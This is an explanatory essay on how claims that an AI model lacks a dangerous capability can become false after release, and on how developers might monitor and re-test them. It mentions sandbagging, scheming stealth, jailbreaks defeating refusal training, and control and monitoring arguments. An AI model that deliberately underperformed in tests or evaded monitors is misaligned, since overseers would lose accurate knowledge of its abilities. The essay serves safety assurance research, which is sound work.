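# Post-release indicators for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

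## What an inability claim says and how it can become false after release

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model, even without safeguards, cannot do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur break into a power company's network. Developers use such claims to justify releasing models, and the evidence is usually tests they ran shortly before release. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, 2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on inability to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

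A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become false within months of release even if the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds) stay the same, as they often do. Users write better software around the model and connect it to new tools, and occasionally someone discovers that the original tests missed something. Field indicators are things people can observe after release that bear on whether the claim still holds, such as a new record on a public leaderboard or a product update that gives the model a web browser. What an indicator can show depends on exactly what the developer claimed.

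### Safety cases and inability arguments

An inability claim is normally part of a larger argument, whether or not the developer writes that argument down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries, including aviation and rail, now use it. Older safety regulation mostly prescribed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave firms little reason to work out whether the whole system was safe. Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Engineers in these industries keep the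 safety case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system, so an AI safety case that nobody reopened after release would be unusual by their standards. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin, though most practitioners consider them effective.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments that an AI developer might make into four kinds. Suppose the worry is that a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model would be of no real use to them, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be useful but claims that filters and monitoring will stop it from helping. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model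 could help but reliably refuses. The fourth kind, deference, is for much more advanced systems, and relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters, which defeats a control argument. A user who finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's training to refuse, weakens a trustworthiness argument. Neither event undermines an inability argument, because it doesn't depend on filters or refusals. It depends entirely on a measurement of what the model can do, and on that measurement staying accurate for as long as the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues list the second condition as a separate step in the argument, which requires that the model remain incapable even as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.

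### The 2024 cyber template, level by level

The fullest public example of the argument concerns hacking. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote it as a template that a developer could fill in. They were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI).

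They set out the argument in a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. Claims are statements about the world. Broad claims sit at the top of the diagram, and each breaks down into narrower ones until they are specific enough for a test result or an expert's opinion to support directly. In this notation, an argument is the step from one claim to those beneath it. Some steps split a claim into parts, which requires a side-claim that the parts are complete, while others replace a claim about something hard to test with one about something similar and easier to test, which requires a side-claim that the substitute is fair. The diagram also marks defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it.

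**Objective.** The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Below it are claims for several domains, including one that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues chose not to quantify "unacceptable", arguing that a number would suggest more rigour than current tests can deliver. They separate conventional attacks, which use techniques that defenders already know, from novel ones. Testers cannot try attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release for novel attacks.

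A **risk model** describes a route to harm, here by combining an actor, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model "uplifts" a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Uplift means that, with the model's help, the actor performs as well as an actor from a higher tier. The technical non-expert is somebody like a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security. The next tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice, has one to three years of professional experience. Both have at most $1,000 and several weeks to spend, so they differ only in skill. The inability claim is that the model cannot make up for that difference.

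Developers need to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot enable the simplest attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and models, which is often false. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* noted that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find difficult.

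Testing a model's ability to attack a real power grid would be irresponsible, so testers use proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. The template has two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, which makes the scoring automatic. The side-claim is that failure on these exercises predicts failure in real attacks. One defeater is that developers under commercial pressure may pick tasks that their model happens to be bad at. Another is that real attacks may combine skills in ways that separate scores do not capture.

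**Performance threshold.** A score is meaningful only once it is tied to a level of danger. The preferred method is an experiment in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks using only internet search. The apprentices' result becomes the threshold, and the model must not raise a non-expert to that level. This threshold is imperfect because study volunteers lack a criminal's motivation and work under different constraints.

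Testers can compare the results of people who have the model with those of people who don't, or they can run automated tests in which the model attempts the tasks, with or without hints from a supervisor. Goemans and colleagues want automated tests as well as experiments with people because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker would by typing questions into a chat window.

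**No under-elicitation.** Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and a low score proves little if the testers did that work badly. The template distinguishes sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, from "prosaic" under-elicitation, where the testers put in less effort than the actor in the risk model could foreseeably manage. Modest effort may be enough if that actor is an amateur with $1,000, but a claim about a government with a private database of software flaws requires far more. For the most demanding cases, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training over several rounds until the returns diminish. The word "foreseeably" means that the claim depends on a forecast of what other people will manage later, as well as on past test results.

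The template's example is out of date for the strongest models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 9% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks for models from late 2023 and 50% about two years later. AISI uses "apprentice-level" for tasks that need less than a year's experience, so these figures do not correspond exactly to the template's tiers. AISI found that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow suite, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours.

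Developers also make inability claims about higher levels of danger. OpenAI's internal safety policy has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. For a time OpenAI rated its models below that level, which amounts to claiming that they lacked these very advanced capabilities. Then tests of a newer model led OpenAI to announce that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The justification for release now rested on control instead of inability, but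 according to AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, arguments from safeguards will usually still need some claim about what the model cannot do.

### The claim as a formula

To state the claim exactly, let *s*(*e*, *f*) be the score that a given model gets on a given suite of tasks when it has enhancements *e* and affordances *f*.

Enhancements are anything a user does or adds to get better results from the model. They include prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), scaffolds (software that lets a model plan, use tools, retry, and work in several steps or as several copies) and inference compute (the computation used while the model works on a task). Affordances are what the model can access or act on, such as the internet, a tool for running code, memory or laboratory equipment. Goemans and colleagues count a compute budget as an affordance, but it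 fits better with enhancements here because a user decides how much compute to use.

For a class of actor *a* at time *t*, let *E*(*a*, *t*) be all the enhancements open to that actor and *F*(*a*, *t*) all the affordances. The best performance is

*P*(*a*, *t*) = the maximum of *s*(*e*, *f*) over every *e* in *E*(*a*, *t*) and every *f* in *F*(*a*, *t*)

and, with *T* for the level of performance that counts as dangerous, the inability claim is

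*P*(*a*, *t*) < *T* for every *t* in the period that the claim covers.

The elicitation margin is *T* − *P*. The formula follows a question that developers are increasingly asking, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, about what an actor with given resources can elicit over a given timespan. At least one developer's safety policy has a similar rule, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that testers should extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in each threat model.

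Nobody can compute *P*, because that would mean trying every prompt and scaffold an actor might come up with. Testers try some of them at a time *t*₀ and record the best score, *P*₀, so the margin a developer can report is *T* − *P*₀. If the testers used only means that the actor also has, *P*₀ is a lower bound on *P*. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that testers may have a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tuning access that attackers lack. In that case, *P*₀ might start out above *P*.

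The gap between the test and the present has two parts:

*P*(*a*, *t*) − *P*₀ = [*P*(*a*, *t*₀) − *P*₀] + [*P*(*a*, *t*) − *P*(*a*, *t*₀)]

The first bracketed term is what the testers missed at the time, and the second is what has changed since. The claim becomes false when their sum reaches *T* − *P*₀, even if neither term would have been enough alone.

This works only if the developer states which *e* and *f* the claim covers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a provider should publish its result as a lower bound, together with the test conditions.

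Real safety cases can fall short of this. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. The reviewers also wanted the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, because the company was working to improve some of the abilities that the case said were lacking. A later reworking of that case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), relies mostly on control measures. It still lists as an open defeater the possibility that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth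 that the evaluated model lacked.

### How *P* rises while the weights stay fixed

The weights appear in the formula only through *s*. Even if they stay fixed, *P* can rise as *E* and *F* grow, because the maximum over a larger set is never smaller than the maximum over a set it contains. Enhancements tend to accumulate because, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues observe, the method for building a scaffold spreads freely once it is known. Affordances are easier to withdraw, since a developer that hosts a model can remove a tool. But users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, choose the tools themselves.

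Goemans, Altman and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains" and distinguish three that already matter. Inference gain comes from spending more computation on a task. Systems gain comes from what people build around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combines a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Asset gain comes from something the testers never had, such as classified data. These gains can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite an example in which GPT-4 Turbo, with a new scaffold, went from exploiting 5% of one type of vulnerability to 71% on a single attempt.

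Goemans, Altman and colleagues consider a reasonable objection to their own argument. Many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model may still set the limit, and scaffolds may only help to reach it. They reply that more actors can reach dangerous results as the general level of accessible capability rises, even if the best models still set the upper limit. The objection matters a good deal for a single deployed model, because a scaffold that greatly improves one model may do little for a weaker one, and someone has to run the weaker model with the scaffold to find out.

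Although the claim is about "fixed weights", what a user's fine-tuned copy can do counts towards *P*, because fine-tuning is one of the enhancements in *E*. An update by the developer does not count, because it replaces the model that the claim was about. Updates can matter as much as new releases. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, one of which no model had solved before.

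### An invented example: Model X

Model X is a hypothetical model, and all its numbers are invented. Its developer claims that it cannot raise a technical non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The test suite has 100 capture-the-flag tasks. Apprentices with only internet search solve 40 of them on average, so the danger level *T* is 40%. In testing, non-experts using Model X scored at most 25%, with the model given a simple scaffold and a code runner but no internet access. The elicitation margin is therefore 15 percentage points, and the claim fails if the best score grows by a factor of 1.6.

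The field indicators that might undermine this claim fall into four groups, according to what they reveal.

| What the indicator reveals | What it changes in the formula | What somebody might observe |
|---|---|---|
| A new enhancement | *E* grows, so *P* may rise | A public scaffold tops an agent leaderboard; a fine-tuned copy appears online |
| A new affordance | *F* grows, so *P* may rise | The developer adds a browser or a long-term memory |
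| An error in the original test | *P*₀ was too low, or *T* was too high | A repeat of the test scores higher with methods that existed at release |
| Evidence from other models and trends | Nothing directly; it alters how likely it is that *P* has passed *T* | A comparable model passes the suite; scores across the field climb faster than expected |

Suppose a new scaffold appears on a code-sharing site and raises Model X's score to 35%, 5 points below the claim's threshold. Suppose the developer separately adds a web browser, which raises the score to 33% with the old scaffold. The claim still holds after either change alone. But the new scaffold and the browser together might reach 42%, which would make the claim false because *P* is a maximum over combinations. A monitoring team that checked each change only against the original set-up would miss this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues note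 that many breakthroughs come from several kinds of gain at once.

An inability claim can also fail because the original test was flawed, even if nothing changes after release. Balesni and colleagues name four assumptions behind any inability argument that rests on tests: the list of dangerous capabilities is complete, the tasks cover the whole list, the tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment, and the elicitation came close to the model's ceiling. If the last one fails for Model X, *P*₀ was too low. Suppose a better prompt, already available at release, would have raised the score to 33%. A later scaffold worth another 8 points would then bring the total to 41%, although either gain alone fits inside the margin. Failures of the other assumptions are harder to see in the score, because they mean that the suite measured the wrong thing or that the danger level was set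 in the wrong place. For example, if the apprentices in the study were unusually good and typical ones solve only 32 tasks, the margin was 7 points from the beginning.

Evidence from other models is the least direct. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 of AISI's cyber tasks as the most cyber-capable models released four months before it. This result helps in judging how soon a level of ability becomes widely available, but it does not show what GLM-5.2 or its rivals would score with better scaffolds. A trend across successive new models also does not measure how much any one of them improves after release. If a model much like Model X climbed from 25% to 45% with a new scaffold, Model X's developer would have good reason to test its own model with the same scaffold. Until it did, the claim about Model X would be in doubt but not shown to be false.

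## The view that a claim can be kept valid by watching its assumptions

One response to these problems is to keep checking the safety case after release. The developer writes down what the inability claim assumes and chooses something to monitor for each assumption. If monitoring suggests that an assumption no longer holds, the developer re-tests the model or restricts it. People who take this view accept that pre-release tests go out of date, but they think the developer only has to notice changes early enough to act on them, not predict everything users will build.

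The argument is strongest for a model that the developer hosts on its own servers. Model X's developer would know about a new browser tool in advance because it would add the tool itself. It would not know about a new scaffold in advance, but people often publish good scaffolds, and the developer can then run its test suite with them. If the score is too high, it can withdraw a tool, limit access or take the model offline. Each new round of tests also gives the developer another chance to find what the first round missed.

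Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because no engineer can foresee everything that will happen on a public road. They already have a standard for checking a safety case after release.

### Safety performance indicators

According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the UL 4600 standard leaves whoever writes the safety case to define what "safe" means and to show that the vehicle meets that definition. The standard also requires developers to check the case against measurements, using safety performance indicators.

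*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who gives much of the credit to Aaron Kane, defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric has to come from measurement, not theory. If it crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to repair their argument. Many useful metrics don't qualify. Passengers care how smoothly a car corners, for example, but this may have little to do with crashes. Even knowing that a camera misses 1% of objects is of little use until someone works out how many misses the other sensors can make up for.

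In a set of slides, Koopman (2021) breaks the claim that a vehicle avoids pedestrians into three parts: it detects them, manoeuvres around the ones it detects, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. Suppose the engineers accept a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians because the car's other sensors will catch them. The cars compare the camera's detections with those of the other sensors and report the misses. If the camera turns out to miss 3% at dusk, the claim about detection is false as written, even though no car has hit anyone. The engineers might keep the cars off the road at dusk until they have retrained the detector.

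The rate of missed detections is a leading indicator, because it gives a warning before anyone is hurt. Collisions are a lagging indicator, and they can be hard to interpret. Koopman gives the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the fleet has exceeded this rate. If incidents are independent and happen at exactly the permitted rate, a fleet that drives 50 million kilometres has a 39% chance of at least one, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. The engineers therefore have to look at the whole fleet's history.

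*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. UL 4600 also recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with what the lagging ones later recorded, so that engineers can recalibrate. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response might be to reduce the vehicles' speed, bar them from certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

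Ratiu and colleagues stress that a crossed threshold means a claim is false, but that a claim can also be false when its indicator has not crossed the threshold. Safety cases are too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim, and some warnings will come too late. Their partial remedy is a second layer of indicators that monitors the first. One of these detects serious losses that happened without any first-layer indicator crossing its threshold, since each such loss reveals a gap in the monitoring.

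Aviation researchers are working on similar methods. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) derived indicators from the safety case for an aircraft that taxis autonomously and used measurements of them to revise the aircraft's risk assessment.

For Model X, a suitable indicator might be the model's best score on the 100-task suite with any public scaffold, measured monthly, with a limit below 40%. The number of new papers about AI agents would not qualify, because no particular number of papers bears on the claim.

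The analogy with cars is imperfect. A car company can collect data from its whole fleet and will usually hear about collisions, but an AI developer may never learn that a customer used its model in a break-in. The developer therefore has less lagging data and must rely more on leading indicators, many of which concern tools that other people have built. A score on practice tasks is also further removed from real harm than a camera's failure to see a pedestrian. Koopman treats a crossed limit as proof that a claim about a vehicle is false, but for an inability claim it makes sense to treat it only as evidence against the claim.

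Some researchers have tried to adapt the method to AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose reusable patterns for safety cases, including one for systems that keep changing, and want developers to link claims to live metrics. They also note that many companies build applications on another firm's model, which that firm may update without notice. The company's safety case could then describe a model it no longer uses.

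### What the cyber template already watches

The 2024 cyber template contains several parts of a monitoring system. Goemans and colleagues labelled every item in their diagram, using C for claims, E for evidence and D for defeaters. Claim C2.2 concerns novel cyberattacks, and three pieces of evidence support it:

- **E2.1, threat monitoring.** The developer watches how people use the system, including in downstream products, as well as the wider threat landscape. It would probably work with government agencies and specialist firms, join groups that share intelligence about attacks, and review new research.
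- **E2.2, a revision protocol.** A policy document attached to the safety case sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change, for example because a new kind of attack appears.
- **E2.3, an emergency protocol.** This describes how the developer would promptly take the system offline if there were evidence that the safety case was failing.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge two defeaters. A novel attack could cause harm before the developer can notice and respond, especially if the model is open-source and the developer no longer controls it (D2.1). Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market (D2.2). They leave both defeaters unresolved in the template, although they think a full safety case should include mitigations.

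Safety performance indicators would help somewhat with D2.2. A developer that has published a limit, and said what it will do if the model crosses it, will find it harder to explain away a bad result. But the limit doesn't reduce the cost of a shutdown, and the developer could still rewrite its policy.

A separate part of the template deals with new enhancements. To show that they have elicited the model's abilities well, testers could continuously monitor leaderboards for AI agents, along with GitHub, where programmers share code, and arXiv, where researchers post papers (E8.2). These sources may show how people are getting better results from similar models. Goemans and colleagues list leaderboards such as SWE-bench, for software engineering, and Cybench, for cybersecurity. The list will need updating, because a leaderboard cannot show further progress once the top agents score close to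 the maximum.

Defeater D8.1 is that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. A criminal group with an excellent hacking scaffold, for example, has no reason to submit it to a leaderboard. Public channels therefore show what the open community can do, and attackers may be ahead of it. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting cautious capability thresholds to mitigate this.

The template does not explicitly connect the revision protocol, which supports the claim about novel attacks, with the monitoring of leaderboards, which supports the claim about elicitation. Goemans and colleagues do not say that a developer should repeat its tests and revise the case after a jump on a leaderboard, though a broad reading of "circumstances" would cover such a jump. To keep the inability claim valid, a developer would have to add that rule and decide how big a jump would trigger it.

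### Re-testing in fixed periods

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, outlines a way to organise the re-testing. When a developer tests for misuse, a red team plays the attackers, and the result is reliable only if the team is at least as capable as the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors might well be more capable than all the world's lone-wolf terrorists, but no team can stand in for the whole machine learning community, which will keep improving scaffolds and fine-tuning methods while the model is in use.

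The proposal is to treat a changing deployment as a series of periods in which nothing changes. For each period, the developer tests the model under conditions that cautiously approximate the current ones, then repeats the tests as methods advance. The red team can read the same published work as terrorists, so it does not have to outdo the research community. This is perhaps the best argument for the view, because testers' methods can improve along with attackers'. The argument works less well for attackers who develop methods in private, such as a government's hackers.

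Redwood Research does not specify how long the periods should be, but the formula for the inability claim gives a rough guide. Let *P*ₖ be the best score at the latest test and *m* an allowance for what the testers missed. Let *g* be the most that the best score could rise in a month, *d* the number of months between tests, and *r* the number of months it takes to run a new test and respond. In the worst case, the score starts to rise immediately after a test, and goes on rising until the developer has responded to the next one. The claim stays true throughout if

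*P*ₖ + *m* + *g*(*d* + *r*) < *T*

Model X scored 25% and its danger level is 40%. Suppose the testers missed up to 5 points and the score can rise by up to 2 points a month. Then *d* + *r* must be less than 5 months, so a developer that tests every 3 months has less than 2 months to finish each round and act on it. But if a new scaffold can add 10 points overnight, no testing schedule is fast enough. The developer would have to re-test as soon as the scaffold appeared, and the claim might already be false by then.

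The proposal works only if the AI software stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can both notice a dangerous improvement and act on it. If somebody steals the weights, a new test may still show that the inability claim has become false, but the developer cannot take the model back. Redwood Research describes the scheme only briefly before turning to deployments that don't change, so it is an untested outline.

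### Do AI safety cases cover a model's whole life?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety engineering specialists at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method, including the through-life approach of older industries. Most work on AI safety cases concerns a finished model, which the developer argues is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

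Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in a field where a safety case that nobody looks at again after approval is called "shelf-ware", and a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision is called "paper safety". They acknowledge that several AI researchers mention monitoring after release, but complain that these mentions contain little detail. They do not accuse AI researchers of intending either shelf-ware or paper safety.

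They single out claim C2.2 in the cyber template because Goemans and colleagues attach evidence to it directly, without an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. This omission matters in practice because it leaves unclear what the developer's threat monitoring has to achieve. Evidence that a developer monitors threats does not by itself show that novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk. The developer would have to argue that it could recognise such an attack, that it would do so before much harm occurred, and that its response would work. It could test each of these steps, for example by staging a mock attack and timing the response.

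Feakins, Habli and Morgan want better monitoring, but they also want safety cases to cover decisions made before release, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. That would give developers more assumptions to watch. For instance, if a model lacks dangerous knowledge because of how the developer trained it, the developer should check whether users can restore that knowledge by fine-tuning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan do not show that methods from older industries would work for AI, and they expect difficulties with many of the quantitative ones.

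### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Phuong et al., 2025) shows how these issues arise with a real model. It makes two main claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and of the setting it operates in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on proxy tasks.

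Six people wrote the external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers had no other contact with the company. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that aims for an argument whose conclusion no remaining credible doubt could change. After reading the case independently, the reviewers checked its logic and drew up their own model of the system and the ways it could cause harm. They also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails.

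The reviewers asked whether each set of test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The results for situational awareness were similar. Support for the deployment claim was weaker because a capable model might also fail the tasks if they were too narrow, or if its ability depended on the scaffolds, tools and memory it has in real use. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to Google DeepMind's claim, and the reviewers thought that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being caught.

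These ratings are judgements. The reviewers declined to put numbers on them, and the two who did the weighing found the exercise valuable but did not find its results directly useful. The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it only as research. "Weak support" means that the tests left more doubt about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could scheme successfully than the safety case suggests, not that the model could do so.

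The reviewers' demand for a statement of what would invalidate the case is the part that bears most directly on monitoring. They want developers to specify three things:

- what should trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment
- how reports of near misses and odd behaviour will feed back into the case
- where the case stops applying, in terms of the model version, the setting and measurable levels of capability

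Google DeepMind's limit, that the case covers "immediate successors" within four months, was informal and had no measurable criteria. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company's safety policy allows for updates to safety cases if monitoring after release makes them necessary, but it also gives little detail about what would count as necessary.

Safety performance indicators could meet much of this demand. Google DeepMind has made its tests public, so anyone with access to the model could repeat the stealth tasks with new scaffolds or long-term memory. The company could state in advance the score at which it would suspend the claim.

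The time and labor a review requires are a more serious difficulty. The review took three months, and the case it examined was supposed to last for four, so at that pace an outside opinion would arrive when the case was nearly due for replacement. Six people working full time might do the same work in about three weeks, and later reviews could concentrate on what had changed. But a developer that revised its case every few months would need reviewers on hand all the time.

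### An indicator for each assumption

The table below applies this approach to the cyber template. The assumptions and the idea of watching threats and leaderboards come from Goemans and colleagues. The other entries extend the same reasoning to assumptions that the template includes no monitoring for. One further assumption, that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks, is true by definition and needs no indicator.

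Only some of the entries could become safety performance indicators in Koopman's sense. Apprentices' scores, the model's own score with a new scaffold and the developer's response time are numbers that can have a limit, but a new type of attack is a single event that somebody has to recognise and report. The entries on elicitation and fine-tuning data are weaker than they look, because attackers can hide their methods and data.

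| Assumption in the template | Field indicator | Source of data | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk (C2.2) | A new type of attack that relies on AI | Usage logs, intelligence-sharing groups, government agencies | Start the revision protocol, or the emergency protocol if serious harm is likely |
| The risk models include the easiest routes to harm (C3.x) | Unskilled attackers succeed with AI by a route that is not on the list | Incident reports, police and court records | Add the route to the safety case and test it |
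| Failure on the proxy tasks predicts failure in real attacks (C5.1) | A model that fails the tasks finds or exploits flaws in real software | Vulnerability reports that credit an AI model | Stop relying on the tasks until better ones are ready |
| The threshold matches what real apprentices can do (C5.2) | New groups of apprentices score lower than the original group | Repeat studies with human participants | Lower the threshold and recalculate the margin |
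| The tasks and thresholds cover everything relevant about the test suite (C5.x) | A model with low scores on separate tasks completes an attack that combines them | Tests on simulated networks | Add tasks with several stages |
| The test set-ups reflect how people use the model (C6.x) | The developer plans a new tool, or customers start using the model in a new way | Product plans, summaries of usage | Test the new set-up, before launch if possible |
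| The tests ran and were scored correctly (C7.1) | Outsiders get a higher score with the original set-up | Independent repeats, reports of faults in the test suite | Correct the score and check whether the claim still holds |
| Testers' methods are good enough for the risk model (C8.1) | A new scaffold or prompting method improves similar models | Agent leaderboards, GitHub, arXiv | Test the deployed model with the new method and its current tools |
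| Testers' fine-tuning data is as good as attackers' data (D8.2) | A specialised data set or a fine-tuned hacking model appears | Sites that host models and data, threat intelligence | Fine-tune the model on similar data and re-test |
| The model did not deliberately underperform (C8.2) | The model shows a skill in ordinary use that it lacked in tests | Samples of usage logs | Treat the old scores as unreliable and repeat the tests with fine-tuning |
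| There is no other cause of under-elicitation (C8.x) | A score rises and neither poor elicitation nor deliberate underperformance explains it | Investigations of unexpected test results | Add the new cause to the safety case and look for it in other tests |
| The developer can take the system offline in time (E2.3) | A drill takes longer than the safety case allows | Timed drills, records of past alerts | Restrict risky uses until the developer passes a new drill |

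## The view that the margin must be built in before release

Monitoring can miss misuse because people who misuse a model have good reason to hide how they do it. Another response is to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if its test results are so far below the dangerous level that later improvements, including secret ones, are unlikely to close the gap. Monitoring can still help, but the claim should stay true even if monitoring fails.

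### The case for relying on distance

Suppose Model X scored 25% in testing and its danger level is 40%, which leaves a margin of 15 percentage points. If a criminal group builds a private scaffold that raises the model's best score by 8 points, to 33%, the claim is still true, even if the developer never hears about the scaffold. With a margin of only 5 points, the same scaffold would make the claim false, and the developer's monthly chart of public scaffolds would not show the change.

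Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, which is a reason for conservative evaluations. The company makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to work much harder than it does.

A margin matters most when the developer can do little after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the safety case for an open-source model may need more foresight, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Even with a hosted model, the developer loses less by holding back a release than by withdrawing a popular product, because no customers depend on the model before release.

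Distance from the threshold also makes the argument less sensitive to testing errors. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that even a significant measurement error would not suggest that a model far below a threshold was close to it. Near the threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score could mean real progress towards a dangerous capability.

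### Conservative thresholds and alert thresholds

A conservative threshold is a danger level that the developer sets below its best estimate. Goemans and colleagues propose it to mitigate the risks from secret enhancements and from attackers with better fine-tuning data than the testers. If the threshold is conservative enough, a model can perform somewhat better in the real world than it did in testing without becoming dangerous. They do not say how conservative the threshold should be.

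Model X's developer might set the limit at 30%, although apprentices solve 40% of the tasks. Model X would then pass with a score 5 points below the limit and 15 points below the apprentices' score. The drawback is that a model scoring 32% would fail, and its developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release even if nobody would ever have made that model dangerous.

An alert threshold leaves the danger level unchanged and adds a lower level that prompts the developer to act. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used this method. It defined "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose heightened risk, and called for "early warning evaluations" to signal when a model might reach one of these levels before the next round of tests. If a model triggered the warning before suitable protections were ready, the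 company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

An alert threshold guarantees a margin at release only if the developer refuses to release models that have crossed it, or stops claiming that those models lack the capability. Otherwise, crossing it is a warning that the margin is getting small.

### Re-testing intervals in company policies

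Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that version called for a new assessment every three months to account for post-training enhancements. It also specified a 6× buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation.

In 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, training data, computation and improvements in algorithms. By the company's rough estimate, a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

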